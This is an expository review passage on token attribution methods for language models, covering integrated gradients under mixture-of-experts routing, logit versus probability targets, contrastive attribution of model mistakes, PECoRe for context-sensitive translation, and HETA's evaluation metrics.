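A researcher can also hold an internal decision fixed, such as how the model routes tokens. Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has many alternative feedforward parts, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The model may switch experts along the path of integrated gradients, and the output may jump. A jump has no gradient, so the scores omit it and no longer add up to the change in output.

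With 200 points on the path, the sum of the scores differed from the change in the logit by a median of 47% of that change across 60 questions. The median gap fell to 17% when Nguyen made the model keep the experts it had chosen for the real input. But the baseline output then comes from a model that can't choose new experts, so the scores explain that restricted model.

The incomplete scores were still useful, since removing tokens in the order of their scores did better than random orders for 91% of the answer tokens. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with performance on this test (−0.26), so completeness is a poor way to decide whether such scores are worth using.

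### Logits, probabilities and alternatives

The researcher also has to choose whether to explain a token's logit, probability or log probability. This choice can change the ranking of prompt tokens. For OLMoE, the rankings correlated at only 0.57 between logits and log probabilities, 0.62 between logits and probabilities, and 0.47 between log probabilities and probabilities.

We can see why from the gradients. Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. For the chosen token $y$,

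$$\nabla \log p_y=\nabla z_y-\sum_v p_v\nabla z_v \qquad\qquad \nabla p_y=p_y\,\nabla\log p_y$$

A word that raises every logit by the same amount gets a positive score for the logit of "nine" but a score of zero for its log probability, because it doesn't make "nine" any more likely. The second formula multiplies the first by a positive number, so at a single input the gradient ranks tokens identically for probabilities and log probabilities. Integrated gradients add up the gradients at many inputs along a path, and $p_y$ changes from one input to the next, so points where "nine" is very unlikely contribute little to the probability version. This may be why Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients were the only gradient method for which the choice between logits and probabilities mattered much.

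When we compare a token with an alternative, the difference between their log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The sum over the vocabulary cancels, so the other tokens' logits don't affect the comparison. The researcher still has to choose the alternative, and that choice affects what the scores explain. For example, comparing "nine" with "ten" isolates the choice of time better than comparing "nine" with "noon", which also involves how the model expresses the time.

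### Explaining a wrong token against a right one

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study real mistakes by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, maths, coding and long tasks with software tools. For each mistake, they looked for the first token where the text went wrong and an alternative token that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then explained the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the alternative.

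One comparison of attribution methods used 60 randomly selected failures. In each, the highest-scoring tokens were masked one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures where the first choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Changing the output by masking about two tokens is impressive, since the prompts averaged 54 tokens in the instruction benchmark and over 12,000 in the tool-use benchmark. The two versions of relevance propagation did about equally well. The cited gradient method may have done worse partly because it scores tokens with a norm, which has no sign. It therefore can't separate input tokens that favour the wrong output token from those that oppose it, and masking an opposing token would make the mistake more likely.

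The test is limited because the masked text is unnatural and the model's new first choice doesn't have to be correct. The comparison also has no random baseline to show how easily these predictions change.

Tan and colleagues also compare the methods on a request for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The model begins with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then adds a comma. They use each method to explain why the model produced the comma rather than "and". The gradient highlights words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while relevance propagation gives more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". They take this as a sign that the gradient is less faithful.

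I don't think this follows. The model broke the rule about commas, so it may not have relied enough on the rule's words. Faithful scores could then be low on the rule and high on "Shakespearean", since that style makes commas likely. A mask with 1s on the rule marks what the model should have used. Tan and colleagues use this kind of mismatch between scores and mask as a diagnosis in their main analysis. They say the smallest model gave "commas" too little weight against the comma, and find that neglect of relevant tokens was the most common pattern across all four benchmarks.

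Explaining one token against another also works only for some mistakes. Between 17% and 41% of the failures had a usable pair, depending on the benchmark. Most of the others had no single alternative token that would have corrected the answer. Even with a usable pair, many maths failures remained unexplained. One model continued "$(1.0175)^{20}\approx 1.4$" with a 0 instead of a 1, and no input token seems responsible for a mistake in arithmetic. In such a case, a mask on the numbers in the question could agree well with the attribution scores without explaining the mistake.

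### Translations that depend on earlier sentences

In the examples so far, the researcher already knew which output token to explain. PECoRe, a method by Sarti and colleagues, first finds which words of a translation depend on the context, then looks for the cues in the context that influenced them. For example, French has two words for "they", "ils" and "elles", and a translator may need an earlier sentence to choose between them.

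The model first translates a sentence with the earlier sentences as context. PECoRe then removes the context, reruns the model on the same translation, and measures how much its predictions change at each word. A word counts as context-sensitive if the change is more than one standard deviation above the average for that sentence. Finally, PECoRe computes scores for the difference between the predictions with and without context, and selects the highest-scoring context tokens as cues.

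Both steps were evaluated against human annotations on 650 English–French examples, which cover pronouns and words with several meanings. The change in the model's whole set of predictions identified context-sensitive words well, while the share of attribution on the context identified them poorly. This is further evidence against the self-attribution fallacy, because a word can depend on a passage that receives only a small part of the total score.

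Their results also show how often a sensible mask can mark tokens the model doesn't rely on. On film and television dialogue, their best model translated the ambiguous word correctly in 83% of examples, but in only 58% was it right with the context and wrong without it. In the other 25%, it was right even without the context, so it didn't need the cue that annotators had marked. It may have defaulted to the masculine pronoun, which happened to be correct.

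Agreement with the annotated cues fell when PECoRe selected the words to explain instead of starting from the annotators' choices. Sarti and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluation can overstate agreement because it supplies the words that have a known explanation. They also found that cues were harder to detect in a model that used earlier French translations as well as the English sentences than in one that used only the English. But they trained the two models separately, so the larger set of eligible tokens may not be the only reason.

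PECoRe can find reliance on tokens that no annotator would expect to matter. When a model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", PECoRe traced the colon to the time "10:00" in an earlier sentence. A mask based on human judgement would probably have a 0 at "10:00". If the aim is to discover how a model uses context, disagreement with the mask may be the most interesting result.

A general version of PECoRe is now a command in Inseq, a software library for explaining generated text. Later methods for generative models differ in which outputs they explain and which tokens can receive credit. According to Nguyen's classification, ContextCite (2024) explains the probability of a whole answer and credits only sources in the context, while CAGE (2025) also credits text the model has already written. Jacobian Scopes (2026) has versions for a single logit, the full set of predictions and the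 model's confidence. A ranking of these methods against one mask would partly reflect these differences in outputs and eligible tokens.

### When the gradient vanishes

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, is also designed for models that write from left to right. They argue that first-order methods miss some influence because of saturation, where the gradient is near zero, so HETA adds second derivatives and the effect of masking each token:

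$$A_i=M_i\big(\tfrac12 S_i+\tfrac12 I_i\big)$$

$M_i$ measures how much of the attention flow from token $i$ reaches the prediction position. $S_i$ is the size of the second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when token $i$ is masked. All three are nonnegative, so a high score doesn't show whether the token supported or opposed the answer.

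But second derivatives don't always solve this problem. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\log(1+e^z)$, which is nearly flat when $z$ is very negative. At $z=-10$, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005. Moving to $z=5$ raises the function by 5, but an estimate that uses both derivatives predicts a rise of less than 0.01. The masking term is more likely to detect the influence because it measures the effect of a large change.

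Their tests suggest that the second derivatives help. They compared the tokens HETA selected with the evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking had marked in the 2,000 items that join a story to a science passage. The F1 score was 0.81 for the full method, 0.72 without second derivatives, 0.69 without masking and 0.64 without the attention term. Integrated gradients scored 0.49.

### Comparing the evidence with the story

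Pramanik and colleagues also compare the credit on the two passages. They rescale the scores so that the story and the science passage together have a total of 1, then subtract the credit on the whole story from the credit on the marked evidence:

$$\text{DSA}=\sum_{i\in\text{evidence}}A_i-\sum_{j\in\text{story}}A_j$$

HETA's averages ranged from 4.25 to 5.10 across four models. The next best method, ReAgent, had 3.35 to 3.78, and integrated gradients had −0.41 to −0.28. But nonnegative scores that sum to 1 can't give a result above 1, so HETA's results must either be on a different scale from the formula's or contain an error. Until that is resolved, the size of its advantage on this measure means little.

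A negative DSA can also be better than chance. Suppose the story has 20 tokens, the science passage has 15, and three of those 15 are marked. A method that gives every token the same score would get a DSA of −0.49, so integrated gradients may have done somewhat better than chance. Because the story always comes first, a method that favours recent tokens would do well without finding any evidence. Reversing the order of the two passages in half of the items would test for this.

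HETA's measured advantage also varies widely between removal tests. With GPT-J and texts that place distracting sentences between related words, one test that alters tokens according to their scores gave HETA 10.3 and integrated gradients 1.87. A conventional deletion test with the same model and texts gave HETA 0.60, the competing method GiLOT 0.59, and integrated gradients 0.52. HETA ranked first in both tests, but the deletion test suggests that its lead over the best alternative is small.

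### What a mask from another model can establish

To check the masks made by the two OpenAI models, two human experts marked 200 of the items. The experts agreed with 93% of the tokens that both models had marked, and the models had marked 88% of the tokens that the experts considered necessary. This is good evidence that the mask resembles what an expert would produce, and using the models costs much less than having experts mark 2,000 items.

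But the models under study may not have needed those tokens. A model asked where photosynthesis takes place may have learned the answer in training and produce "leaves" because of the word "photosynthesis" in the question. DSA would not detect this, because it counts only the scores on the two passages. A method could get a high DSA by placing 5% of the original score on the marked evidence, even if the other 95% went to the question.

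A mask from another model can show where the evidence is, and agreement with the mask can show that an attribution method finds that evidence. To test whether the model being explained relies on the evidence, a researcher can change "leaves" to "roots" in the science passage and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every item takes at least 2,000 extra forward passes. The mask would be verified for items where the answer changes, and the share of remaining items would show how often the model answers without relying on the passage.
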